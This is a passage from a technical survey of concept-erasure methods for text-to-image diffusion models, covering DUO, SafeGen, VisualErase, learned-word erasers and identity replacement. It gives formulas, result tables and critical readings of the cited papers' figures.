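Removing particular images is a different goal from removing a feature they share. Alberti and colleagues want a model to stop generating the forgotten images "unless generalizable" from the remaining data. If the remaining data contain many other watermarked photos, a model that meets this standard will still draw watermarks. For example, deleting 200 of the watermarked photos in Liu and colleagues' web collection would lower the share of watermarked photos only from 50% to 49.9%.

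Making a model forget a set of images removes a feature they share if the set includes nearly every training image with that feature and the model can't reconstruct it from the rest. The T-shirt experiment meets both conditions. Alberti and colleagues added copies of a single T-shirt picture to a set of handwritten digits, and a model can't learn to draw T-shirts from digits. Removing a whole class of objects nearly meets both conditions too.

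Many features don't meet the second condition. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) distinguishes between removing information from a model's training data and suppressing the model's outputs, because models combine patterns from their data into new images. A model trained without pictures of red hats could probably still draw one if its training data included red coats and black hats.

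Removing a feature doesn't remove the images. A model that has stopped drawing watermarks might still reproduce a memorised photo without its watermark. That wouldn't satisfy someone who has asked a company to delete their photo under data protection law.

The two goals also require opposite kinds of generalisation. Training on 200 examples to remove a watermark has to affect millions of other possible pictures with watermarks, while training to remove one portrait should affect as little else as possible. So a good result with SISS on a single portrait is no evidence that SISS can remove glasses from all portraits. If the forget set is self-generated, its images were probably never in the training data, so only the effect on other images matters.

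ReTrack could serve either goal, depending on the retain set. If that set includes other watermarked photos, the model may learn to replace one watermarked bathroom with another. If it includes only clean photos, every replacement is clean, and the model may learn to avoid watermarks in general. Shi and colleagues didn't test this. Even with only clean photos, the closest one would probably show a different bathroom, so the model would also learn to change the tiles and taps. A counterpart image showing the same bathroom without the watermark would avoid that.

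## What do matched pairs of images add?

A counterpart image is an edited copy of an unwanted picture that lacks the target concept and keeps everything else. A model can learn what to drop from the difference between the two pictures, and what to keep from what they share. For example, if the unwanted picture shows a bathroom with a watermark, the counterpart shows the same bathroom without the watermark.

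Most work on such pairs deals with nudity. In *Direct Unlearning Optimization for Robust and Safe Text-to-Image Models*, Park, Yun and colleagues (2024) use a picture of a naked woman in a forest to explain why pairs are needed. Pairing it with a copy in which the woman wears clothes shows that only the nudity should be removed.

### Making a clean copy

Park and colleagues call their eraser Direct Unlearning Optimization, or DUO. First, Stable Diffusion draws an unsafe picture from the prompt "naked". Swapping the unsafe word for a safe one and generating again doesn't give a good counterpart, because other things in the picture often change too. DUO instead uses SDEdit, an editing method that adds noise to an image and then lets a diffusion model remove it under a different prompt:

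1. Add noise to the unsafe picture, up to three-quarters of the way through the noise schedule.
2. Remove the noise with "dressed" as the prompt and "naked" as the negative prompt.
3. Check both pictures with NudeNet, an automatic nudity detector. Generate again if the first picture shows no nudity or the second one still does.

The two pictures in a pair match only roughly. On Stable Diffusion's standard schedule, the noisy latent at that point is about 0.24 times the original plus 0.97 times random noise. The pose and layout can survive this much noise, but fine details can't, so Park and colleagues overstate the match when they write that the two pictures differ only in the unsafe concept. Adding less noise would give a closer copy but might leave some of the nudity in place.

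DUO doesn't need many pairs. Park and colleagues made 256 pairs for nudity, and when they varied the number from 1 to 1,024, the results stopped improving at 64.

### Training the model to prefer the clean copy

DUO trains on the pairs with a preference loss, the kind that developers of language models use to make a model favour the answers people prefer. Nobody has to compare the two images in a pair, because the clean copy is always the preferred one.

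Write $z_t^+$ for the noisy clean copy and $z_t^-$ for the noisy unsafe picture. For each of them, $\Delta$ is the amount by which fine-tuning has raised the noise-prediction error above that of the original model, whose weights are $\theta^*$. The loss is:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \operatorname{sigmoid}\big(\beta(\Delta^- - \Delta^+)\big)\right], \qquad \Delta^{\pm} = \lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t^{\pm}, t)\rVert_2^2 - \lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t^{\pm}, t)\rVert_2^2$$

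The loss falls when the model gets worse at restoring the unsafe picture relative to the clean one. Unlike in plain gradient ascent, the push to widen this gap fades toward zero as the gap grows. The push is proportional to $\operatorname{sigmoid}(-\beta(\Delta^- - \Delta^+))$, which starts at 0.5. When the gap reaches 0.01, this factor has fallen to 0.27 if $\beta$ is 100, and to 0.007 if $\beta$ is 500. A higher $\beta$ therefore keeps the model closer to the original but allows less erasure.

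The formula also shows why the pictures should match. If both get the same noise, the network makes nearly the same error on both wherever they are identical, so a change in how it draws tiles raises $\Delta^+$ and $\Delta^-$ by about the same amount and barely changes the loss. These effects would not cancel with an unrelated clean picture, but they partly cancel with SDEdit's rough copies.

This is the standard form of the loss, as Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025) give it in *Diffusion-SDPO*, with a constant factor absorbed into $\beta$. Park and colleagues' printed equation has a plus sign instead of a minus before the original model's error on the unsafe picture. This is almost certainly a misprint, because the sentence below their equation uses the minus, and with the plus the push would be close to zero from the first update.

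Fu and colleagues also found a weakness in the loss: it depends only on the gap between the errors on the two pictures. If the error rises by 0.01 on the preferred picture and by 0.03 on the other, the loss falls even though the model has become worse at both. They saw this happen when they fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on human preferences, and the pictures deteriorated. Their remedy weakens the push away from the disliked picture whenever that push would raise the error on the preferred one.

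Park and colleagues may have run into the same problem, since they found that the preference loss alone damaged the model too much. They added a penalty for any change in the model's prediction when the input is pure noise. Pure noise contains nothing of the unsafe picture, so the penalty shouldn't interfere with the erasure. Without the penalty, at low values of $\beta$, the model's pictures for ordinary captions became unrecognisable.

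### What DUO removes and what it damages

Park and colleagues tested DUO on Stable Diffusion 1.4 against three attacks. The first searches for prompts whose embeddings resemble those of unsafe prompts, the second replaces words that a filter would block with invented ones, and the third uses access to the weights to learn a new token from unsafe pictures. DUO blocked nearly 90% of the attempts to bring nudity back under each attack, at settings that changed ordinary pictures about as little as the best name-based erasers in the comparison did.

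DUO's model drew acceptable pictures under the first attack but completely corrupted ones under the learned-token attack. Both count as successful defences because the detector finds no nudity in either. A corrupted picture is a reasonable response to an attack, but it would be a poor response to an innocent prompt that happens to bring up nudity.

Ordinary pictures kept their quality. FID on COCO captions rose from 13.52 to 13.65 with $\beta$ at 500 and to 13.59 with $\beta$ at 250. The CLIP score fell from 30.95 to 30.84 with $\beta$ at 250, but the paper prints 19.88 for 500. A fall that large would mean the pictures had little to do with their prompts. The figure is probably a misprint for a number close to 31, since 500 is the gentler setting and it would be strange for it to do far more damage than 250.

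Violence was harder to erase because violent images have too little in common for one round of training to cover. Park and colleagues split the concept into blood, suffering, guns and horror, and made 64 pairs for each. For blood, the unsafe prompt was "a man, bleeding" and the safe one "a man, in comfort". They trained a separate small set of additional weights on each of the four categories and then merged them. The defence was weaker than for nudity, and strengthening it reduced image quality more, with FID rising from 13.37 at a $\beta$ of 1,000 to 18.28 at a $\beta$ of 500.

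Someone has to choose which kinds of picture go on such a list, and the model may still draw whatever is left out. For example, a picture of a man throwing a punch is violent but needn't show blood or a gun. Lists of words to erase have the same problem.

DUO also affects harmless things that look like the target. After removing violence, Park and colleagues generated pictures of ketchup, tomato sauce and strawberry jam and compared them with the original model's, using LPIPS, a measure of how different two images look (0 means identical). In one comparison, DUO scored 0.18 at its gentler setting and 0.28 at its stronger one. ESD scored 0.58, but the name-based eraser SPM scored only 0.11. An eraser that targets what blood looks like will also affect other red liquids, which is less likely with one that targets the word "blood". Park and colleagues suggest including similar-looking things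 in the pairs, but didn't try it.

### Training towards a blur

A clean copy doesn't have to look realistic. In *SafeGen*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) took 100 pornographic pictures from a public dataset and ran a program that covers naked areas with a thick mosaic. The model then learned to turn the noisy version of each nude picture into the pixelated one. To protect ordinary pictures, they also trained the model in the normal way on 100 everyday photos of people.

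SafeGen uses no text. During training the prompt is always empty, and only the self-attention layers change. The aim is that the model pixelates nudity whatever words led to it. The table compares SafeGen with ESD by the reduction in the number of exposed body parts that NudeNet found:

| Test prompts | ESD | SafeGen |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual prompts from I2P | 63.9% | 92.7% |
| Attack prompts with ordinary words | 84.2% | 98.2% |
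| Attack prompts with invented words | 85.3% | 98.0% |
| Captions of pornographic pictures | 74.4% | 99.4% |

On the captions, the number of exposed parts fell from 4,533 to 27. The choice of training pictures made little difference, since five random sets of 100 left between 27 and 32 exposed parts. FID on ordinary captions rose only from 20.05 to 20.31.

The figure for attack prompts with ordinary words is uncertain. Another table in the paper gives 92.8% for SafeGen alone on these prompts and 98.2% for SafeGen combined with the strongest setting of Safe Latent Diffusion. The headline results may therefore come partly from Safe Latent Diffusion, a text-based method. A third table gives 99.0% for SafeGen with one picture per prompt, so the difference could also come from sampling.

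Other researchers have measured smaller reductions. *SafeGuider* (2025) reports reductions of between 59% and 92% on several sets of adversarial prompts. In *AEGIS* (2026), a paper on a newer defence, SafeGen cut the number of exposed parts from 252 to 44 (83%), and ESD cut it to 139.

SafeGen seems to have learned to spoil explicit pictures more thoroughly than its training examples did, which had their naked areas pixelated. Li, Yang and colleagues asked 82 people to judge pictures from SafeGen and pictures from the original model that were pixelated afterwards with the same mosaic program used on the training examples. On average, people found 46% of the pixelated pictures sexually explicit, but only 0.07% of SafeGen's.

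This is a disadvantage when the user meant no harm. *PromptSafe* (2025) describes SafeGen's results as often "semantically void or vague", but a person who asked for a beach scene would want a swimmer in a swimsuit. Park and colleagues also worry that training on blurred pictures could harm the model overall, though SafeGen's scores on ordinary captions show little sign of this. The approach would make no sense for watermarks, because a pixelated patch across a picture of a bathroom is no better than a watermark.

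SafeGen can also censor harmless pictures, such as those of nude sculptures. Li, Yang and colleagues report that adding pictures of sculptures and of men in beach shorts to the everyday photos helps the model distinguish harmless pictures from those it should censor. This supports Park and colleagues' suggestion about similar-looking things, at least for nudity.

### Choosing exactly where the model should go

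VisualErase, which Xiang and colleagues published in October 2026, trains the model to turn each unwanted picture into a realistic counterpart. They made the pairs differently for each target:

- For Van Gogh's style, they took 100 pictures and extracted the edges and the depth of each scene. Stable Diffusion then redrew the whole picture realistically while following both, ten times per picture.
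- For Taylor Swift's face, a celebrity detector located the face, and Stable Diffusion redrew it as an invented person with the same pose, expression and lighting. They made six versions for each of 50 pictures and kept the best.
- For nudity, NudeNet's detections showed where clothing should go, and an inpainting model, which redraws part of a picture, added it. This gave 109 pairs.

The face and nudity pairs match much better than DUO's because everything outside the edited area was copied back from the source picture. In the Taylor Swift set, no pixels differ outside the face area.

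The training target has the same formula as ReTrack's, with the edited copy in place of the closest picture in the retain set. Let $z_{\text{src}}$ be the latent of the unwanted picture, $z_t$ the same latent after adding noise $\epsilon$, and $z_{\text{ref}}$ the latent of the counterpart. The network should predict:

$$\epsilon_{\text{target}} = \frac{z_t - \alpha_t z_{\text{ref}}}{\sigma_t} = \epsilon + \frac{\alpha_t}{\sigma_t}\,(z_{\text{src}} - z_{\text{ref}})$$

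Suppose each picture is a single number, 1 for the source and 0 for the counterpart. With $\alpha_t = 0.8$, $\sigma_t = 0.6$ and noise of 0.5, the noisy source is $0.8 \times 1 + 0.6 \times 0.5 = 1.1$. The target is $(1.1 - 0.8 \times 0)/0.6 = 1.83$. A model that predicts 1.83 denoises the picture to $(1.1 - 0.6 \times 1.83)/0.8 = 0$, the counterpart.

Using an edited copy makes a large difference. Where source and counterpart are identical, the second term of the target is zero and only the true noise $\epsilon$ remains, so the model gets ordinary training on the tiles and taps. Only the edited area has an unusual target. (The match isn't perfect, because the encoder mixes neighbouring pixels when it computes the latents.)

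SafeGen's target, as printed, is the noise plus the difference between the two latents, without the factor $\alpha_t/\sigma_t$. In the example this gives 1.5, and the model ends up at 0.25 instead of 0. At higher noise levels it would overshoot. Since SafeGen only has to spoil the picture, the inaccuracy may not matter much.

In VisualErase, the factor $\alpha_t/\sigma_t$ grows as the noise shrinks, from 1.33 in the example to about 10 at $\sigma_t = 0.1$. Unless the training program corrects for this, the largest errors come from nearly finished pictures, although the sampler settles a picture's main features much earlier. The results below suggest that this didn't prevent erasure.

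### Why train without a prompt as well?

At every update, VisualErase applies the target to both the prediction made with the picture's prompt and the prediction made with an empty prompt. If training used just the picture's prompt, the model could learn to avoid the concept only when the text calls for it.

Guidance is another reason to train both predictions, since the sampler combines them. In the one-number example, 1 means the concept is there and 0 means it's gone. With a guidance scale of 7.5, if only the prediction with the prompt has moved to 0, the combined result is $1 + 7.5 \times (0 - 1) = -6.5$, far beyond the counterpart. If only the prediction without the prompt has moved, the result is $0 + 7.5 \times (1 - 0) = 7.5$, so guidance exaggerates the concept. The result is 0 only if both have moved. In practice the two predictions share weights, so training one also changes the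 other, and the real effects are much milder.

Besides being the destinations for their source pictures, the counterparts also serve as the retain set, the examples of what the model should still draw as usual. This means no separate collection of ordinary pictures is needed. Xiang and colleagues add noise to each counterpart and train the edited model to make the same prediction as the original model, using the picture's prompt half of the time and an empty prompt otherwise.

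An experiment on Van Gogh's style shows what each part contributes. Its main measure is a text-free probe, a test of whether the model can still produce the concept when no text is involved:

| Training | Text-free probe succeeds | FID |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted prediction only | 66% | 16.0 |
| Unprompted prediction only | 2% | 25.3 |
| Both predictions | 0% | 22.0 |
| Both predictions and retention | 0% | 14.7 |

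The original model scored 76% on the probe, so training with the prompt alone barely changed the score. Training without the prompt produced nearly all of the erasure but reduced image quality, and the retention loss restored most of that quality. This is encouraging for implicit concepts such as watermarks, which have no prompt of their own and are most naturally removed from the unprompted prediction.

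Which weights are trained matters for a similar reason. When Xiang and colleagues trained only the parts of cross-attention that process the text, the probe still succeeded 46% of the time. When they trained only self-attention, as SafeGen does, the probe never succeeded, but an attack with adversarial prompts recovered the style in 3 of 50 cases. Training all the attention layers stopped both the probe and the attack. Chance could explain the difference between 3 cases and none, but not the drop from 46%.

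### How well VisualErase works

Xiang and colleagues tried seven attacks on each edited model. Six look for prompts or embeddings that bring the concept back, and the seventh is the text-free probe, which the same group developed. The table gives figures for the original Stable Diffusion 1.4 followed by those for VisualErase:

| Target | Appears when asked for | Most successful attack | Text-free probe | FID |
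|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van Gogh's style | 76% → 0% | 96% → 0% | 76% → 0% | 14.0 → 14.7 |
| Taylor Swift's face | 100% → 0% | 100% → 8% | 100% → 6% | 14.0 → 13.8 |
| Nudity | 36% → 0% | 71% → 0.1% | 42% → 0% | 14.0 → 15.5 |

CLIP scores stayed within 0.1 points of the original 26.6. Training on Van Gogh's style took 14 minutes on one high-end graphics card, not counting the time to make the pairs.

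These are very good results, but they rely on a celebrity detector to identify pictures of Taylor Swift. Xiang and colleagues print all eight pictures that counted as successes for three prompt attacks, and they see no likeness to her in any of them. They don't say this about the 6% under the text-free probe, so a trace of the face may remain.

For nudity, the measured success of attacks depends heavily on the judge. Xiang and colleagues found that NudeNet, a nudity detector, often raised false alarms on blurred pictures, suits of armour and puppets, so they built their own judge around a model that can answer questions about images. The most successful attack on VisualErase worked in 36 of 118 cases (31%) according to NudeNet, but in none according to their judge. For the text-free probe, the figure is 19.5% with NudeNet and zero with their judge.

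The new judge is strict about what counts as nudity. On 83 pictures that the researchers had labelled, it raised no false alarms but missed 4 of the 19 explicit ones. The researchers had also used these pictures to set its thresholds, so it may do somewhat worse on others. If it catches 79% of explicit pictures, an attack with a true success rate of 3% would have about a 6% chance of scoring zero in 118 cases. The real rate is probably low, but the test is not precise enough to show that it is zero.

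The edited model also sometimes draws a blur or a censor-like texture over the body, even though the counterpart to every nude image in its examples shows natural clothing. This is possibly because the 109 examples show different clothes on each body, and the average of many outfits is a blur. Xiang and colleagues count such pictures as successes, which is fair when the prompt is an attack but less fair when it is innocent.

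Xiang and colleagues also tested only one painter, one celebrity and one kind of unsafe content. They tried to erase the tench, a fish, but give no figures because the image classifier labeled fishing scenes and blurred objects as tench. Nudity needed a different training method. Training all the attention layers left the text-free probe at 6.8%, so they trained a selected tenth of the weights outside cross-attention, for five times as many updates. A new target might also need its own tuning.

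### What it takes to make a pair

Training on pairs doesn't require a word for the target, but making the pairs usually requires a word or a detector. DUO needs a model that responds to the word "naked" well enough both to draw nudity and to avoid it. SafeGen needs a program that can find naked areas. VisualErase needs a celebrity detector for faces and NudeNet for bodies. The style pairs don't need a detector, because the editor redraws the whole picture.

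Replacing a private person's face in a portrait doesn't require knowing the person's name. A celebrity detector won't recognise the person, but an ordinary face detector can find the only face in the picture. A face-recognition network could then check that the new face belongs to somebody else.

Making matched pairs also requires an editor that doesn't refuse the edit. In September 2026, Xiang and colleagues asked a commercial GPT-based image service to replace Taylor Swift's face, and it refused twice. When they had it generate new pictures from descriptions of the scenes, it changed the poses, the objects and the viewpoint, so the results were useless as counterparts. They didn't upload any nude pictures, but anyone who wants to erase sensitive content will probably need an editor that runs on their own computer.

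Matched pairs are still hard to make for "broken" bedrooms, because no detector can locate the fault and an image model used to repair the room may introduce another. A person could mark the faulty area by hand and have an inpainting model attempt the repair several times. If 64 pairs are enough, as in DUO's experiments on nudity, this would take hours rather than weeks.

### Would it work for watermarks and QR codes?

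Park and colleagues tested nudity and violence, Li, Yang and colleagues tested nudity, and Xiang and colleagues tested the three targets above. There doesn't seem to be a published test of matched pairs on watermarks, QR codes or stray text, so what follows is untested reasoning.

DUO's way of making pairs would partly fail for watermarks. The negative prompt "watermark" doesn't steer Stable Diffusion away from them, so it wouldn't help SDEdit's denoising step remove them. But only about 11% of the model's pictures have a watermark, so adding a lot of noise to a watermarked picture and then denoising it with an ordinary prompt will often produce a clean version by chance. A detector can be used to discard the versions that still have a watermark. However, other details in the picture, such as tiles and taps, will also have changed.

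Inpainting would give a closer match. A detector finds the watermark, and an inpainting model redraws that part, as VisualErase does with clothing. This works best for a small logo in a corner or a compact QR code. With a faint mark across the whole picture, the model would have to redraw most of the original.

The simplest way to make matched pairs may be to add watermarks to clean pictures, which is much easier than removing them. Someone could generate a few hundred pictures, keep the clean ones, and paste watermarks on copies of them. The two pictures in each pair would then differ only in the watermark, and making the pairs would require neither an editor nor the word "watermark". Liu and colleagues created their contaminated training set this way, by pasting QR codes onto cartoons. The same method works for stray text, but not for nudity or broken bedrooms.

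Pasted watermarks may differ from the ones the model draws. In the earlier experiments on nudity, training on the model's own pictures erased more than training on real ones, and the same could be true for watermarks. As a precaution, it would be sensible to combine pairs made by pasting marks with pairs made by inpainting the model's own watermarked pictures, and to vary the subjects, as with any forget set.

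Outside the watermark, the training target is the ordinary one, so learning to erase the mark should do little damage to the rest of the picture. But watermarks could be harder to erase than nudity. A faint watermark changes the latent only slightly, so the difference $z_{\text{src}} - z_{\text{ref}}$ is small, and the network's usual prediction errors may obscure it. A QR code, with its sharp black and white squares, would give a much stronger signal.

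Similar-looking content also needs protection. Removing QR codes could spoil chessboards and crosswords, and removing stray text could spoil shop signs that the user asked for. Pictures of such content would belong in the retain set with the counterparts.

This would be easy to test with Liu and colleagues' prompts and detector. An eraser trained on pairs would change the model's weights, so it would be an improvement for a developer who wants to release the model even if it only matched the 7.31% that Geom-Erasing reached with a negative prompt.

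## Can example images take the place of a prompt?

Matched pairs show the model what to draw instead of the unwanted picture. Another approach turns the example images into a condition, a set of numbers that the network processes like a prompt, and then erases that condition as if it were a word. This approach doesn't require editing the images, and it works with an eraser such as ESD with little change.

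### Learning a word from images

Textual inversion is a technique for teaching Stable Diffusion a new subject from a few photos. It adds a made-up word to the vocabulary and trains only that word's vector $v$, which has 768 numbers in Stable Diffusion 1.4. The network stays frozen, and training looks for the vector that best helps it predict the noise in the example images:

$$v^* = \arg\min_v \mathbb{E}_{z,\epsilon,t}\left[\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, v, t)\rVert_2^2\right]$$

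Liu and colleagues learned their location tokens for model removal in much the same way.

*Forget-Me-Not* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) can first use textual inversion to learn a word for a concept that is hard to describe. The method then adds noise to an example image and runs the network on it with the learned word in the prompt. Training minimizes the sum of the squared attention scores that link the word to locations in the picture, so the network learns to ignore the word. The method changes only the cross-attention layers and can take as few as 35 updates, or about 30 seconds. Tuning the whole denoising network also worked, but it sometimes ruined the model before the concept was gone.

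For concepts that a prompt describes well, erasing with the learned word preserved more of the original poses and details than erasing with the ordinary name. But when Zhang and colleagues erased airplanes, the learned word failed even though the name worked. They suspect that suppressing attention to the vector learned for airplanes quickly damaged the model.

Forget-Me-Not also used eight generated images to remove nudity, and the paper shows four examples in which it disappeared. But in a larger test, Li and colleagues report that a model edited with Forget-Me-Not still drew nudity for 88% of ordinary I2P prompts, compared with 20% for ESD.

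In *Erasing Concepts from Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Few-shot Unlearning*, Fuchi and Takagi (2024) reverse the sign of the textual inversion loss. They change the text encoder, rather than learn a new word, to raise the noise-prediction error on four real photos with captions that name the target. Only the encoder's feed-forward layers and its last self-attention layer change. With two photos per update, a proper noun takes eight updates and a common noun takes ten, which is less than ten seconds of training.

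After such a small change, the name tends to take on a related meaning. "Eiffel Tower" produced some other tower, "Snoopy" a dog, and "banana" something like other fruit. The result depends on the training images. The Eiffel Tower was still recognisable in some pictures after training on two photos, and clearly recognisable after training on random noise. Erasing a concept also weakened neighbouring ones. Erasing Monet's style lowered its CLIP score from 0.276 to 0.179 and the score for Van Gogh's style from 0.264 to 0.207. The method failed on churches and parachutes. Fuchi and Takagi suggest that the word "church" may cover too much of the encoder's space.

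Both methods weaken the link between a word and a picture. This does little against watermarks, because no user will type the made-up word involved. Fuchi and Takagi's method is also easy to undo. It leaves the denoising network unchanged, so anyone with the weights can restore the concept by loading the original text encoder, which is public.

### A learned word as a negative prompt

A learned word is more useful if the sampler steers away from it. Shin, Na and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Prompt-Based Safety Guidance Is Ineffective for Unlearned Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, using models they had already fine-tuned with DUO, the eraser from Park and colleagues.

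Shin and colleagues combined DUO with Safe Latent Diffusion and SAFREE, two methods that work during sampling. SAFREE adjusts the vectors of a prompt when they come close to those of unsafe words. Both methods normally use a list of terms, such as "nudity" and "erotic art". Shin and colleagues replaced the list with a single word vector, which they learned separately for each fine-tuned model from 77 images of nudity or 150 of violence, all generated by the original Stable Diffusion. Learning a vector took 3,000 updates, or about 15 minutes.

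The test used 95 adversarial prompts for nudity and 150 I2P prompts for violence. The table gives the share of images that a detector judged safe, with Safe Latent Diffusion as the sampling method. A higher $\beta$ means DUO changed the model less.

| Target | $\beta$ | DUO alone | With the list of terms | With the learned word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 250 | 90% | 95% | 100% |
| Nudity | 500 | 93% | 94% | 98% |
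| Nudity | 1,000 | 72% | 72% | 99% |
| Nudity | 2,000 | 44% | 48% | 94% |
| Violence | 250 | 61% | 56% | 62% |
| Violence | 500 | 75% | 77% | 81% |
| Violence | 1,000 | 61% | 76% | 88% |
| Violence | 2,000 | 19% | 58% | 76% |

Shin and colleagues' explanation is that fine-tuning teaches a model to ignore the listed terms, so steering away from them no longer has any effect. The nudity results fit this. The list raised the safe share by at most five percentage points, and with SAFREE it sometimes lowered it, from 93% to 84% at a $\beta$ of 500. But for violence, the list tripled the safe share of the most lightly edited model, so "ineffective" is too strong a word there.

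The nudity results have another possible explanation. The prompts were designed to get past defences, so the list might have failed against them even without fine-tuning. Results for the unedited model with the same list would settle the question, but the tables don't include them.

The learned word clearly helps, but a developer could also fine-tune harder, so comparing the two requires measuring how much each changes the pictures. Shin and colleagues measured similarity as one minus LPIPS, so a picture identical to the original model's scores 1. For nudity, the lightest fine-tuning plus the learned word gave 94% safe images with a similarity of 0.71, practically the same as DUO alone at a $\beta$ of 500, which gave 93% and 0.70. The learned word has an advantage when the developer wants more safety than that. At a $\beta$ of 1,000 it reached 99% with a similarity of 0.63, while DUO alone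 at its strongest reached only 90% with 0.54. The learned word also did much better on violence, especially with SAFREE, where it reached 95% with a similarity of 0.68, compared with 75% and 0.63 for the best result from DUO alone.

These similarity scores appear to come from the unsafe test prompts, where a successful defence has to change the picture. They are therefore little evidence of how the learned word affects a picture of a bathroom.

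A word learned from one DUO model also worked on the others, and for nudity at least 90% of their images were safe. The original Stable Diffusion drew an unsafe picture when prompted with the same word. A developer could therefore learn the word once and reuse it, but publishing it would give users a working prompt for nudity.

For watermarks, the closest experiment is Liu and colleagues' use of learned tokens as a negative prompt for the original model. One way to build the effect of such a word into the weights might be to put it into ESD's target and train the unprompted prediction towards that target:

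$$\epsilon_\theta(z_t, t) \;\to\; \epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t, t) - \eta\,[\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t, v^*, t) - \epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t, t)]$$

The prompted predictions would need the same correction, for the reason given earlier for VisualErase. There doesn't seem to be a published test of this on watermarks. The approach would work only if the learned word represents the watermark and little else, so the example images should show many different subjects.

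### Feeding images in beside the text

Li and colleagues' eraser, Co-Erasing, uses an image encoder and doesn't need to learn a word. It keeps ESD's target but replaces the condition $c$ with a text condition and an image condition together. Each cross-attention layer gets a second branch for the image, with its own keys and values, and adds the two outputs:

$$Z = \text{Attention}(Q, K_{\text{text}}, V_{\text{text}}) + \text{Attention}(Q, K_{\text{image}}, V_{\text{image}})$$

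The text supplies 77 vectors and the image supplies four. The weights for the image branch come from IP-Adapter, a public add-on that lets Stable Diffusion take an image as a prompt. Each update uses one image picked at random from the forget set. After training, the developer removes the image branch, leaving an ordinary text-to-image model with changed weights.

A picture of a church may also contain trees, and erasing everything in it would damage the model's trees. Li and colleagues therefore filter the image features with the concept's name. Write $E_{\text{image}}$ for the encoded image and $E_{\text{text}}$ for the encoded word. The filtered condition is:

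$$c_{\text{image}} = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{E_{\text{image}} E_{\text{text}}^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right) E_{\text{text}}$$

In their example, the filter picks out the cross and the Gothic windows and ignores the trees.

The word plays a larger role in the formula than the description suggests. A softmax produces positive weights that add up to 1, so each filtered vector is a weighted average of text vectors, and the image only sets the weights. If the code follows the formula, none of the image's own features reach the eraser once the filter is on. The filtered vectors still pass through the image branch's keys and values, so they don't have the same effect as putting the word in the prompt.

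Li and colleagues tested the parts on nudity:

| Condition | Ordinary prompts that gave nudity | Attack success rate | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only (ESD) | 20.42% | 76.05% | 17.29 |
| Text and images | 4.30% | 32.60% | 22.98 |
| Images and filter, no text prompt | 4.24% | 27.12% | 24.56 |
| Text, images and filter | 0.85% | 16.96% | 18.77 |

Adding images to the text more than halved the success rate of attacks but made image quality much worse. The filter recovered most of the quality and halved the success rate again. The third row still depends on words, because the filter needs the word "nudity". Someone whose target has no name would have to leave out both the text and the filter. In that setting, 5.08% of ordinary prompts still produced nudity, and the FID of 25.82 was the worst of all.

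The first row may not be fully comparable with the others, because its percentages match counts out of 142 prompts, while those for both filtered versions match counts out of 118. This mismatch is too small to explain the drop from 76% to 17%, but 76% is also a weak baseline. ESD with the list of ten words described earlier allowed 29.7% of attacks, about the same as images and filter without a text prompt, and its FID was only 17.83. Compared with that list, the full method reduces successful attacks from 35 to 20 out of 118, which is a worthwhile improvement but much smaller than the drop from 76% to 17% suggests. The obvious next experiment would combine the images with all ten words.

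The clearest advantage over text is against attacks that learn a new token from images of the erased concept. This table gives their success rates for ESD, Co-Erasing and AdvUnlearn, a text-based eraser that trains against adversarial prompts:

| Target | ESD | AdvUnlearn | Co-Erasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 75% | 39% | 19% |
| Church | 82% | 36% | 16% |
| Parachute | 66% | 48% | 20% |
| Garbage truck | 80% | 44% | 14% |
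| French horn | 100% | 20% | 12% |

This makes sense, because the attacker's token comes from images and may represent something that no list of words covers.

Li and colleagues' other arguments for images are weaker. One is the CLIP comparison described earlier, in which nude pictures matched other nude pictures better than they matched the word "nudity". But image-text scores are low even for a good match. The original Stable Diffusion's pictures score only about 0.31 against the prompts that produced them. A fairer test would compare the nude pictures with pictures of clothed people. If those scored nearly as high, the similarity would have little to do with nudity.

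They also show that generated images retrieve phrases such as "body as sculpture" and "fashion nude", and take this as evidence that images cover more of the concept than the word does. But a language model had written the phrases to be about nudity, and the images had already gone through the filter with the word "nudity", so almost any phrase they retrieved would have seemed to support the claim.

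### Replacing one person with another

Face generators such as Arc2Face already take a condition computed from an image, so an eraser can work on the same input a user would supply.

Replacing one identity with another comes from work on GANs. *Generative Unlearning for Any Identity* (Seo, Lee and colleagues, 2024) presents GUIDE, a method that uses a separate network to find the input vector that reproduces a person's photo. GUIDE then fine-tunes the generator to draw an anonymous face for that vector. One photo is enough, and the person need not have been in the generator's training data.

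GUIDE replaces the person with something close to an average face, which causes two problems. If every erased person turns into much the same face, an outsider can tell who has been erased. Other people's faces also drift towards the average. *SUGAR* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tried to fix both problems and learns a different replacement for each person. In a test with 60 participants, people recognised the faces that should have stayed the same in 86% of cases with SUGAR, compared with only 1.9% with GUIDE.

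PIU, Cancino Estrada and colleagues' method, brings replacement to Arc2Face. The replacement is called the anchor. Write $c_f$ for the condition of the person to forget and $c_a$ for that of the anchor. When the model receives $c_f$, it should predict:

$$\epsilon_{\text{target}} = \epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t, t, c_a) - \eta\,[\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t, t, c_f) - \epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t, t, c_a)]$$

Suppose a prediction is a single number, 1 for the person and 0 for the anchor. With $\eta$ at 0, the target is 0, and the model learns to draw the anchor. With $\eta$ at 1, the target is −1, which pushes the model past the anchor and further from the person. This extra push was necessary. In one test, raising $\eta$ from 0 to 1 lowered the similarity to the erased person from 0.56 to 0.34. A second loss, with ten times the weight, keeps the predictions for other people as they were. Without it, other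 people's faces also started to turn into the anchor.

The forget set contains only about ten photos per person on average, and a user might supply a different one. Cancino Estrada and colleagues therefore train on random blends of the photos' embeddings:

$$c_f = \sum_k w_k c_k, \qquad w_k \ge 0, \quad \sum_k w_k = 1$$

A blend might be 70% one photo and 30% another. Blending covers the region between the known photos, but not a photo well outside it, perhaps one taken decades earlier. The main ablation doesn't test blending separately, so its contribution is unclear.

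### How similar should the replacement be?

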